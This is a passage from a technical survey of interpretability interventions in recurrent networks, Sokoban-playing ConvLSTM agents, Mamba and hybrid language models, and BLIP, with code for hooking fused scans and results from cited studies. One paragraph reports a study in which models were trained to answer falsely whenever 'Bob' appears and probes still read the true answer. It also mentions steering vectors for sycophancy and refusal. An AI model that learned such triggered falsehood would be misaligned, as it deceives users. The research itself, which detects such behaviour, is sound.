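The third intervention of Csordás and colleagues does the same in the trained networks. It learns a vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each unit, which depends on the position j:

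s(j) = gγ^j + βj + b

h′ = h + s(j) × (E_new − E_old)

The numbers g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each unit, and γ^j lets the scale shrink exponentially. The following table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence, averaged over five networks of each size:

| Units | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
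| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, the intervention's accuracy fell to 21%, which suggests that its success did not come merely from having so many trained parameters. They also confirmed that the search for subspaces can work in small networks, because it succeeded on networks of the same size that they had trained to repeat sequences without receiving their own outputs as input. A linear probe or a small neural network would not have found the onion either, since neither could read the whole sequence from the 64-unit state at once. A probe that removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate.

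The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores symbols by size. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the intervention can imitate the larger networks because those networks' gates also close in order, only more sharply. The case that the smallest networks store symbols by size therefore depends on both the success of the onion intervention and the failure of the subspace interventions.

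The difference is probably due to space. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and 64 units leave little room to keep that many directions apart. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, but the network can read it only in a fixed order, which suits repetition and few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues think large language models may be under similar pressure to save space, but they did not test this.

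The study also shows how the choice of intervention can mislead a researcher. pyvene's `VanillaIntervention` replaces chosen units, and its `RotatedSpaceIntervention` replaces chosen directions, much as the subspace search does. Using either type assumes that each symbol has its own units or directions. A researcher who tried only these two on the 64-unit GRU would get an accuracy near zero and might conclude that its final state doesn't contain the sequence, although the network repeats 97% of sequences correctly from that state. pyvene also lets users define their own types, and one of its examples multiplies an activation by 0.3, so a user could write the onion intervention. But they would first have to suspect that scale matters, which Csordás and colleagues did only after looking at the gates.

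Copying part of a state from one time step to another relies on a similar assumption. In an onion network, a symbol copied from step 6 to step 3 would still have the scale of the sixth position, and the network might decode it three positions too late.

### A puzzle-playing network with three ticks per move

The second example combines recurrence with convolution. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which learns the game by trial and error. It has no built-in model of how moves change the board, yet it behaves as if it plans ahead. For instance, it solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move.

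An LSTM is a recurrent layer with two states, a cell state c and a hidden state h:

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t j_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The layer computes the gates f, i, j and o from its input and the previous hidden state. A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, computes them with small filters, so each state is a stack of channels, and each channel has one cell for every square of the board. The agents in the two studies below have three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. They run through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

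A counter on one of these layers has to track ticks as well as moves. The second tick of the tenth move is the layer's 29th call (9 × 3 + 2). A researcher who wants to change the state "at move 10" must decide whether to change it at the first tick, the last or all three. With an LSTM, the researcher must also choose between the two states, c and h, because overwriting one leaves the old value of the other in place for the next tick.

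### Reading a plan and writing another

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the cell state of a DRC agent. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each probe used only the 32 numbers at the square in question, yet it predicted far better than a probe on the raw picture of the board. Giving the probes the eight surrounding squares as well hardly improved them, so the agent seems to keep the information about a square at the matching position in the cell state.

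The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. In some examples, the researchers added a wall that blocked the planned route, and over the next few steps the arrows changed to show a route around it.

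To test whether the agent follows these plans, they designed levels with a short and a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. The probe for each answer, such as "never" or "down", has a vector of 32 weights, and adding this vector to a cell should make the state there look more like that answer. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to the cells along the short route at every step of the game. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had passed that square. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent had to walk the long way and 200 in which it had to push a box the long way. As a control, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size:

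| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Their results for the agent's route also varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked often and others hardly at all. Disturbing the cells along the short route may sometimes be enough to put the agent off it, whatever the vector represents. The box results in the third layer are more convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

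Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the vectors. Weak vectors had little effect, and overly strong ones lowered the success rate, presumably because they produced states the network never normally reaches. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors on the short route, success fell in both kinds of level, but much more in those where the intervention targeted the agent's own route. They suggest that the agent plans its own path mainly by avoiding squares and plans the boxes' routes in another way.

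A further experiment is especially useful because it made the agent play better, which is harder than making it play worse. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocks the way to a second box inside. The agent makes this mistake every time unless it first has extra steps to stand still. Bush and colleagues wrote part of the correct plan, such as the agent entering the corridor or the box moving aside, into the agent's state at every tick until the box had moved. The agent could then solve levels it otherwise always failed. Random damage is unlikely to have this effect so reliably.

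All these interventions repeatedly wrote a plan into the agent's state. They show that the agent acts on a plan maintained this way, but not how long it would keep a plan written only once.

### Channels that carry the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could often read another DRC agent's plans without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, 32 in each layer, and labelled 59 as path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will later push a box right from there. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels reach up to about 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and the plan for it then moves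 to a short-term channel.

Many of these maps are shifted relative to the board, so a channel may mark each square one or two cells up or to the left of its actual position. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's offset by testing which shift best matched the agent's later moves. Without this correction, an edit at a square's board position would affect the plan for a neighbouring square.

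Their first experiment asked whether the path channels act as memory. Setting a channel to zero would also delete what the network has just computed from the current board. They instead cleared the channel's previous value and recomputed the channel from a single observation, so that it still worked within a move but could carry nothing over a longer time. They measured how much the share of solved levels fell on puzzles of medium difficulty:

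| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row compares equal numbers of channels because the two groups differ in size. Removing the memory of path channels did about four times as much damage as removing that of the other group. This could still be only because path channels have larger activations, but the next experiment tests the channels' meaning more directly.

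In 10,000 situations from recorded games, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels according to their labels in order to make the agent choose a different move. They compared this with editing along the directions that earlier probes had found:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
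| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for the agent | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning because these channels hold the move that the agent is about to make, and the final part of the network reads its action from them. The path channels are a more informative test. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score of the agent channels to the many situations in which the agent is pushing a box, when only the box channels matter. They conclude that probes are worse for interventions because they find any information that predicts behaviour, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is large for the agent's own path but only about 4 percentage points for boxes, where the margins of error, both above 2 points,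 overlap.

### Why the plan doesn't fade

In the LSTM formula, the forget gate f plays the same role as z in the GRU. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the parts of the layer by replacing each with its average at the first tick of every move. Replacing the forget gate lowered the solve rate by 2.7%, and replacing the cell state lowered it by 21.3%. When they replaced the hidden state or any of the other gates, the agent solved no levels. These results suggest that plans don't last for many moves mainly because f keeps most of the old cell state.

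The plan therefore survives mainly because, at each tick, the filters read the old hidden state and write the plan into the new one. An estimate based on the forget gate alone, like the 35% in the GRU example, would be of little use here. Because averaging the cell state had the smaller effect, patching only that state could leave most of this second agent's memory untouched. Edits to the cell state may still be useful, since Bush and colleagues successfully steered their agent through it.

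The filters also build the plan. If a channel for pushing right is active at one cell, some filters extend the route by activating it at the next cell along. Others extend a route backwards from a target or continue it around a corner. Where a route meets a wall, the channel takes a negative value, and the same filters carry this value back along the route, which erases the route. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by making the negative values at walls positive. In one large level, the agent's plan then ran straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers point out that short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between two possible directions.

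In a further experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's state only once, at the start, by writing in two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the agent finished both and took the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. The agent normally prefers short routes, but apparently only because it finishes building them sooner. A sustained intervention could not have shown this so clearly, because the researchers would have been supporting one route or the other throughout.

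Fading does become a problem on large boards. The agent was trained on 10-by-10 boards, including walls, and on much larger ones its plans die out after 10 to 15 squares. It failed zigzag levels wider than 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues then took the filters that update the hidden state and multiplied their weights by 1.2, after which the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. A factor of 1.4 could make the activations chaotic and trap the plan in a loop. Changing the weights affects every square and tick, so small increases compound quickly. If each step passes on 90% of an activation, multiplying by 1.2 raises this to 108%, and the activation would grow tenfold in 30 steps if nothing limited it.

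The last part of the network accepts only the original board size, so for these larger boards the researchers also had to replace it with a small probe that gives the same move 77.9% of the time. Some failures on large boards may therefore come from the probe.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and filters in four more agents they had trained from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels in these agents automatically, with a method that matched their manual labels only moderately well on the first agent. All the agents have the same architecture and play the same game. Sokoban suits this kind of memory unusually well, because a plan can be laid out on the same grid as the board. In the first agent, 21 channels remain unlabelled. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how that agent decides to leave one box halfway and work on another, or why moving the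 agent by a single square sometimes changes its whole plan.

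## Mamba and hybrid language models: a state that is never written out

PyTorch's GRU layer returns all its states at the end of a sequence, but it doesn't let a researcher change one partway through. Mamba, the best-known family of state-space language models, usually runs on faster code that computes the states and then discards them. To change the state such a model carries from one token to the next, a researcher first has to make it available outside that code.

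### A recurrence that changes with every token

A state-space layer in Mamba computes

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the input at token t, h_t the state and y_t the output. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, explain the limits of this with a task called selective copying, in which a model has to repeat some tokens and ignore the filler between them. If the filler varies in length, a layer with fixed matrices fails, because it can't keep one token and skip the next. Mamba therefore computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current input. The step size then determines A and scales B.

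For a single number in the state with a learned decay rate of 1, Gu and Dao's formulas give A_t = exp(−Δ_t) and multiply B_t by 1 − exp(−Δ_t). If Δ_t is 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of the old value and adds 1% of the new one. If Δ_t is 3, it keeps 5% and adds 95%. The GRU's update gate makes the same trade-off, but the GRU computes its gate partly from the previous state, while Δ_t depends only on the layer's input. For a fixed input, every state is a linear function of the earlier states.

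The recurrence is one part of a Mamba block, which replaces both attention and the MLP of a Transformer. The block sends the residual stream along two paths. The first applies a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, then a nonlinear function called SiLU, then the recurrence. The second computes a gate from the current token alone. The block multiplies the two results, projects the product back to the width of the residual stream and adds it to the stream.

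### Why there is no state to hook

Each channel of the layer has its own state. *LowRank-SSM* (2026), which describes a hardware accelerator for Mamba-2, gives the state of one Mamba2-2.7B layer as 128 numbers for each of 5,120 channels, or 655,360 numbers in total. Saving that state at every token of a 1,000-token text would take about 655 million numbers per layer, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. The recurrence's output for the same text is only about 5 million numbers.

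A GPU has a large but slow main memory and a small, fast memory next to its processors. According to the survey *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), Mamba's code loads the inputs and matrices into the fast memory, runs the whole recurrence there and produces the output y. If a text doesn't fit, the code splits it into segments and passes the state from each segment to the next. Training needs the states again to compute gradients, but the code recomputes them because that takes fewer resources than storing them.

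The code doesn't have to go through the tokens in order either. Each step multiplies the state by A and adds b = Bx, and two such steps combine into one, by a rule that *Arcee* (2025), on a Mamba-based image generator, sets out:

(A′, b′) ∘ (A, b) = (A′A, A′b + b′)

Suppose A is 0.5 and B is 1 at every step, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. Steps 2 and 3 combine into (0.25, 2), so the GPU can prepare them before it has the state from step 1. Applied to that state, which is 4, the combined step gives 0.25 × 4 + 2 = 3, the same result as going step by step. Computing the states this way is called a scan. In PyTorch, the fused scan is a single function call that takes x, Δ, A, B and C and returns y, so a hook has no array of states to read or replace.

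### Four ways around the kernel

The most direct solution is to replace the scan with a loop:

```python
h = torch.zeros(batch, channels, n)
ys = []
for t in range(length):
    step = delta[:, t, :, None]
    new = step * B[:, t, None, :] * x[:, t, :, None]
    h = torch.exp(step * A) * h + new
    h = intervene(h, t)            # any function of state and token
    ys.append((h * C[:, t, None, :]).sum(-1) + D * x[:, t])
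y = torch.stack(ys, dim=1)
```

The last term, `D * x`, is a shortcut from the layer's input to its output. The code also uses a common simplification that scales B by Δ itself. The loop is much slower than the scan, but it holds only one state at a time unless the researcher saves more. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used MambaLens, a library that gives every state its own name, such as `blocks.39.hook_h.7` for the state of layer 39 at token position 7.

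A second option is to stop the model at the token of interest. During text generation, the software caches the latest state because the model needs it for the next token. A researcher can run the first part of a text, edit the cached state and continue from there, as with the split GRU sequence. This method still uses the fast code but gives access to only one state per stop.

The third option uses ordinary hooks on the layers around the scan. TransformerLens 3 offers these for both generations of Mamba:

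| Part of the block | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection into the block | `in_proj` | `in_proj` |
| Short convolution | `conv1d` | `conv1d` |
| Source of B, C and Δ | `x_proj`, `dt_proj` | `in_proj` |
| Normalization after the scan | none | `inner_norm` |
| Projection out of the block | `out_proj` | `out_proj` |

None of these is the state, but some of them control it. Setting Δ to nearly zero at one token makes A nearly 1 and removes almost all of the new input, so the state barely changes at that token. A fused routine may use a layer's weights without calling the layer, and then a hook on that layer never runs, so the test with an extreme value is worth doing first. For the second option, TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba` module lists a function that builds the cache for generating text token by token.

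Finally, a researcher can leave the scan alone and calculate what a changed state would have done. A, B and C don't depend on the state, so adding d to the state at token s changes the output at a later token t by exactly

C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1) d.

In the example above, adding 1 to the first state changes the third output by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researcher can add this correction to the scan's output and then run the rest of the model. In Mamba-1, if the nearest hook is on the input of `out_proj`, the researcher first has to multiply the correction by the gate. This shortcut doesn't work for a GRU, because changing the state would also change its gates.

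### Effective attention

The same linearity makes it possible to describe the layer without its state. Substituting each state into the next gives, for the third token,

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3.

The output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, as in attention. The weight of input s in output t is

α(t, s) = C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1) B_s.

With A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the weights are:

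| Output | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the inputs 4, 2 and 1, the last row gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as before. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf proposed this reading in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024). Researchers now use these tables to see which tokens a Mamba layer uses.

The resemblance to attention has limits. *Latent Mamba Operator for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) notes that the layer lacks the softmax step that makes a Transformer's attention weights positive and add up to 1. The last row above adds up to 1.75, and if B or C were negative, some weights would be too. Mamba-1 also has a separate table for each channel, so there is far more to inspect. Ali and his co-authors compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a vision Transformer with 3 attention heads. Mamba-2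 has fewer tables because it uses one decay value for a whole head, which is a group of channels. The TransformerLens function `compute_effective_attention` builds these tables for Mamba-2 so that they can be compared with a Transformer's attention patterns.

### Methods that carried over

Mamba's blocks add their outputs to a residual stream, so methods that act on that stream needed little or no change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) patched activations in Mamba-2.8b and in Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size. Their clean prompts were unfinished factual statements such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model should complete with "basketball". For the corrupted prompt, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé, then restored residual stream vectors from the clean run one at a time.

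On average over 400 facts, restoring a vector mattered at the last token of the subject's name, in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. At the prompt's last token, it had almost no effect up to layer 46 and restored the whole answer after that. Sharma and colleagues found the same two places in Pythia, a Transformer. In Transformers, MLP outputs matter mainly at the subject and attention outputs mainly at the end of the prompt. Mamba's recurrence also mattered mainly at the end, but no component of the Mamba block mattered only at the subject.

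Sharma and colleagues also changed facts in the weights with ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix as a memory in which an input vector retrieves an output vector. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that, for example, the vector for Emmanuel Macron retrieves England as the country he is president of. The method normally edits an MLP, which Mamba doesn't have, so they applied it unchanged to each of the three large projections in a block and tested it on 2,000 facts. Edits to all three worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection worked best overall.

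Circuit discovery also transferred to Mamba. To patch the connection from one layer to a later one without affecting any other, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input and added the earlier layer's output from the corrupted run. The same calculation works in a Transformer because it also has a residual stream.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three further methods on Mamba and on the recurrent language model RWKV. To test the first, steering, they took seven behaviours, such as sycophancy. For each, they subtracted the average residual stream for answers without the behaviour from the average for answers with it, and added the result to the residual stream at different strengths. In Mamba-2.8b, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared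 with 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a Transformer trained on the same data. The method ran on Mamba without modification but wasn't very powerful there, and sycophancy and refusal hardly changed.

The second method was the tuned lens, an improved logit lens that trains a small linear correction for each layer before reading off the predicted token. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and later layers did better than earlier ones, as in Transformers. In Mamba's first layers, it mostly returned the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

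For the third, they trained models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice", where the models answered truthfully, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A common type of probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correct answer was therefore still readable from Mamba's activations when its output was false. As with any probe, this doesn't show whether the model used that information.

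### A name stored one token late

Patching a Mamba layer by token position can fail for a reason that doesn't arise in a Transformer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested the 48-layer model mamba-370m on sentences that name three friends and then repeat two of the names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the text stops after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas". The model completed about 96% of these sentences correctly.

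They first looked for the layers that move the names between tokens. To stop a layer from moving useful information, they fed activations from a corrupted prompt into its convolution at every position. They did this to all layers at once, then restored one layer at a time, each time the one that helped most, until accuracy was back to about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 had looked just as important as layer 39 in ordinary patching, but it was missing from 82% of the sets, so it evidently processes each name in place.

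In layer 39, the recurrence picked up each name one token after it occurred. Either an earlier layer or the short convolution in layer 39 had moved the names. The convolution multiplies the current token and each previous one by separate weights, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could patch these contributions separately. The previous token's contribution carried the name, which points to the convolution. When they patched the states, those from one token after the name onwards mattered. A researcher who edited the recurrence's input at the name's position would therefore have seen little effect and might have ruled out the most important layer.

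With the position corrected, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could swap names. They averaged the recurrence's input over 50 to 100 sentences for each name at each place in the sentence, then subtracted the old name's average and added the new name's. They report that this changed the model's answer to the chosen name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three names in a sentence were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier ones. The model seems to represent a name differently when it occurs again. The swap changes how strongly the layer writes and how quickly it forgets, as well as what it stores, because B, C and Δ also depend on this input.

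### Cutting one token off from another

Attention knockout needed the most redesign. In a Transformer, a researcher can stop token 9 from drawing on token 4 by setting one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The obvious counterpart in Mamba is to subtract α(9, 4) times the fourth input from the ninth output. Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from the token they had cut off.

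One reason is the short convolution, which has already mixed token 4 into the inputs at tokens 5, 6 and 7. The recurrence passes those inputs on too. There is no exact share of token 4 to subtract from them to stop the leak, because SiLU comes between the convolution and the recurrence, and SiLU(a + b) isn't SiLU(a) + SiLU(b).

The input-dependent matrices also make a cut incomplete, because a token both adds to the state and affects how much of the earlier state is kept, and the subtraction removes only what the token added. In the three-token example, cutting the second input removes 0.5 × x_2 from the third output. But the second token also set A_2 = 0.5, which halved the first input's weight from 0.5 to 0.25, and that weight stays at 0.25 after the cut. If the gate is near zero in some channel, cutting a connection there has almost no effect, however large the weight in the table.

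Sharma and colleagues settled for a coarser experiment, replacing the input to the convolution at one token with its average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, in ten neighbouring layers at once. This stops information from that token reaching any later token through the recurrence. Across 700 facts, blocking the subject reduced the probability of the right answer most in the first layers and again in layers 43 to 48. Blocking the other tokens, which specify the relation, reduced it by up to 50% in the early middle layers.

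Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, disagreed that cutting a single connection is impractical. They set individual weights α to zero in nine neighbouring layers and tested 672 facts that all their models completed correctly. For Mamba-2, they had to rewrite the layer so that it computed the table of weights explicitly. Cutting the last token off from the subject somewhat past the middle of the network made the right answer much less likely in every model, including Mamba-1, Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and Transformers such as GPT-2.

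The leak that worried Sharma and colleagues still exists in this experiment, but it mainly affects negative results. A large drop shows that the connection mattered, but when there is no drop, the information may just have passed through the convolution instead.

The two studies agree well about the subject tokens. Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers, so layers 43 to 48 are about 67 to 75% of the way through, and Endy and colleagues place the most sensitive layers at about 70%. The studies seem to disagree about the relation tokens, which Endy and colleagues found to matter only in later layers, but their interventions differed. Sharma and colleagues blocked the relation's influence on every later token, while Endy and colleagues cut only its direct connection to the last token. Both results would follow if information first moves among the relation tokens and only later to the end of the prompt.

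Endy and colleagues also found that the Transformers depended heavily on the first token of the text, whatever it was, while the Mamba models didn't. When they cut the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain this result. The cut may make the model more certain of whichever token it already prefers. They tested only facts that the model already got right, so greater certainty would always look like better recall. Repeating the test on facts that the model gets wrong would help to check this explanation.

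Their last experiment used the fact that each channel forgets at its own learned rate. Cutting only the slowest third of the channels between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, and cutting the fastest third had almost none. This is partly true by definition, since a channel that forgets quickly has little left to cut after a few tokens. But Δ can also slow the forgetting at particular tokens, and the result shows that it doesn't do so enough for the fastest channels to matter here.

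In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) argue that earlier methods don't capture the interactions between individual tokens in a Mamba layer precisely enough. They propose a new way to split a layer's output into contributions from each token.

### Steering the state itself

In a recurrent model, steering can also act on the state. Paulo and colleagues computed a second steering vector from the states of Mamba and RWKV, in the same way as for the residual stream, and it also changed the models' behaviour. Using both vectors together had a slightly larger effect than using one, but smaller than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that the second vector adds less because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

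They also tried adding a state vector only once, just before RWKV began its answer to "Tell me a story about dogs", whereas steering through the residual stream usually adds the vector at every token. The vector was the difference between the states for "Use French." and "Write in English.", at half strength, and the model told the story in French. This doesn't prove that the edit lasted in the state, because the model receives its own first few French words as input, and those could be enough to keep it writing in French. A researcher could separate the two explanations by feeding the model the same fixed English text after the edited and unedited states and comparing its predictions at each token.

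### Why hybrids matter now

The main reason to develop these methods is to study hybrid models, which combine layers that keep a fixed-size state, such as Mamba's, with attention layers. A fixed-size state can't hold everything in a long text, so models that rely on it alone are worse at finding specific details. Attention stores every earlier token, which makes details easy to look up, but it gets slower as the text grows. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by the developers of Mamba-3, reports timings for models of about 1.5 billion parameters running on 128 texts at once. Reading 16,384 tokens and generating as many took 141 seconds with Mamba-3 and 977 seconds with a Llama Transformer. The developers predict that future language models will mostly be hybrids.

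Many developers already combine recurrent layers with attention. *Samba* (2024) describes an early hybrid that alternates Mamba layers with attention to a limited window of recent tokens. Falcon-H1 and Kimi Linear followed in 2025. The *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ember-1 among the open-weight models of 2026. Ember-1 reuses the design of Kimi K3. Like Kimi K3.1 Pro, it combines attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which despite its name is a linear recurrence with a fixed-size state. Before this layer stores a new value, it removes part of what the state already holds under a similar key. A token can therefore erase one particular earlier token's contribution and leave the others alone, which makes the problem with knockouts more serious than in Mamba.

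In a hybrid, information about a token can reach the end of the text through the recurrent state, through attention, or through both. If either route is enough, cutting only one changes nothing, so the researcher has to cut each route separately and then both together. Endy and colleagues' window of nine neighbouring layers would include both kinds of layer in most hybrids, so a researcher using it could tell that the information passed through that part of the model but not by which route. Editing only the state has a similar problem, since later attention layers can still retrieve the original tokens.

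None of the studies of Mamba and RWKV described above tested a hybrid. Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena 7B, a hybrid available at the time, because it contains attention. The developers of Mamba-3 write that they don't fully understand how the two kinds of layer in a hybrid interact. For instance, they found that an optional normalization step helped the model handle longer texts in one artificial test but made it slightly worse at finding details in real texts.

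Mamba-3 also drops the separate short convolution, so there is no `conv1d` module to hook. Its new recurrence includes a similar step that mixes neighbouring tokens. To repeat the experiment that located the names in layer 39, a researcher would have to separate the contributions inside the recurrence, which again runs in fused kernels.

The state in Mamba-3 is also complex-valued, so pairs of numbers can rotate as well as shrink. Suppose each step halves a pair and turns it by 90 degrees, and the layer writes to and reads from the first number of the pair. An input of 1 starts as (1, 0), becomes (0, 0.5) after one step and (−0.25, 0) after two. The weights of the first three inputs in the third output are therefore −0.25, 0 and 1, whereas without rotation they would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The second input has no effect on this output, but it is still in the state and will affect the next one.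 In Mamba-3 the angle depends on the input, so before copying a state or a steering vector from one token to another, a researcher would have to correct for the rotation between them.

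## BLIP: choosing the altered input when the input is a picture

Sharma and colleagues traced a fact through Mamba by replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in the prompt. A photograph is harder to alter because it has no words to swap, and almost any change to its pixels alters several things at once. Researchers first dealt with this by using random noise, and later by using pairs of related pictures. Separate teams have tried both methods on BLIP, a model that answers questions about images.

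### How a picture reaches BLIP's answer

The image encoder in *BLIP* (Li et al., 2022) is an ordinary vision Transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors, one for each patch, and the encoder adds one for the whole image, for a total of 577.

A question encoder with 12 blocks then processes the question. Each block has a cross-attention layer between its self-attention and its MLP. Self-attention works within the question, while cross-attention brings in information from the picture. For text token t, a cross-attention head computes

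output(t) = Σ α(t, p) v(p),

where v(p) is a vector computed from image vector p. The weights α(t, p) add up to 1 and depend on how well the token matches each image vector. Finally, an answer decoder produces the answer. Its cross-attention draws on the finished question vectors, so the picture can affect the answer only through the question encoder.

This gives a researcher three main places for a hook. A change to the 577 vectors alters the picture for all later layers. A change to a cross-attention output alters only what the text takes from the picture at that layer. A change to a token's vector after a whole block alters everything the token has gathered so far. In Hugging Face's version of BLIP, patching one cross-attention head looks roughly like this:

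```python
block = model.text_encoder.encoder.layer[3]

def patch_head(module, args):
    heads = args[0].clone()
    heads[..., :64] = clean_heads[..., :64]   # head 0 of 12
    return (heads,)

handle = block.crossattention.output.dense.register_forward_pre_hook(
    patch_head)
```

Each head outputs 64 numbers per token. `dense` combines the heads, so its input is the last place where their outputs are separate. `clean_heads` holds the input to `dense` from the clean run.

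The design also allows an exact test of the hooks. If a researcher restores the clean cross-attention outputs in all 12 blocks at every token, BLIP should give its clean answer for any input picture.

### Noise on every part of the picture

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took their questions from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs with one-word answers. BLIP answered 80% of the colour questions correctly, but only 26% of those about locations and 3% of those about numbers, partly because it wrote digits where the dataset has words. They therefore used colour questions for the tracing, such as one about the colour of a cow.

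The researchers left the photograph unchanged and corrupted all 577 vectors that represent it. The paper describes this as adding noise, but its method multiplies the vectors by noise with a mean of 1 and an adjustable standard deviation. They tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each. They chose 5 because too little noise leaves hardly anything to restore, and no patch restores the answer when there is too much. They then restored one text token at one layer at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

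Patching restored much only at layer 11, the last layer, of the question encoder and at layers 9 to 11 of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process vision and language separately until the end, or that the final layers may override the earlier ones. BLIP's structure gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. After a patch at layer 5, six more cross-attention layers can use the noisy image vectors to corrupt the token again, while no cross-attention layers follow a patch at layer 11.

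The team released their code as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They also wrote that they didn't understand why some parts of BLIP are more sensitive to noise than others, or why more noise doesn't always lower performance.

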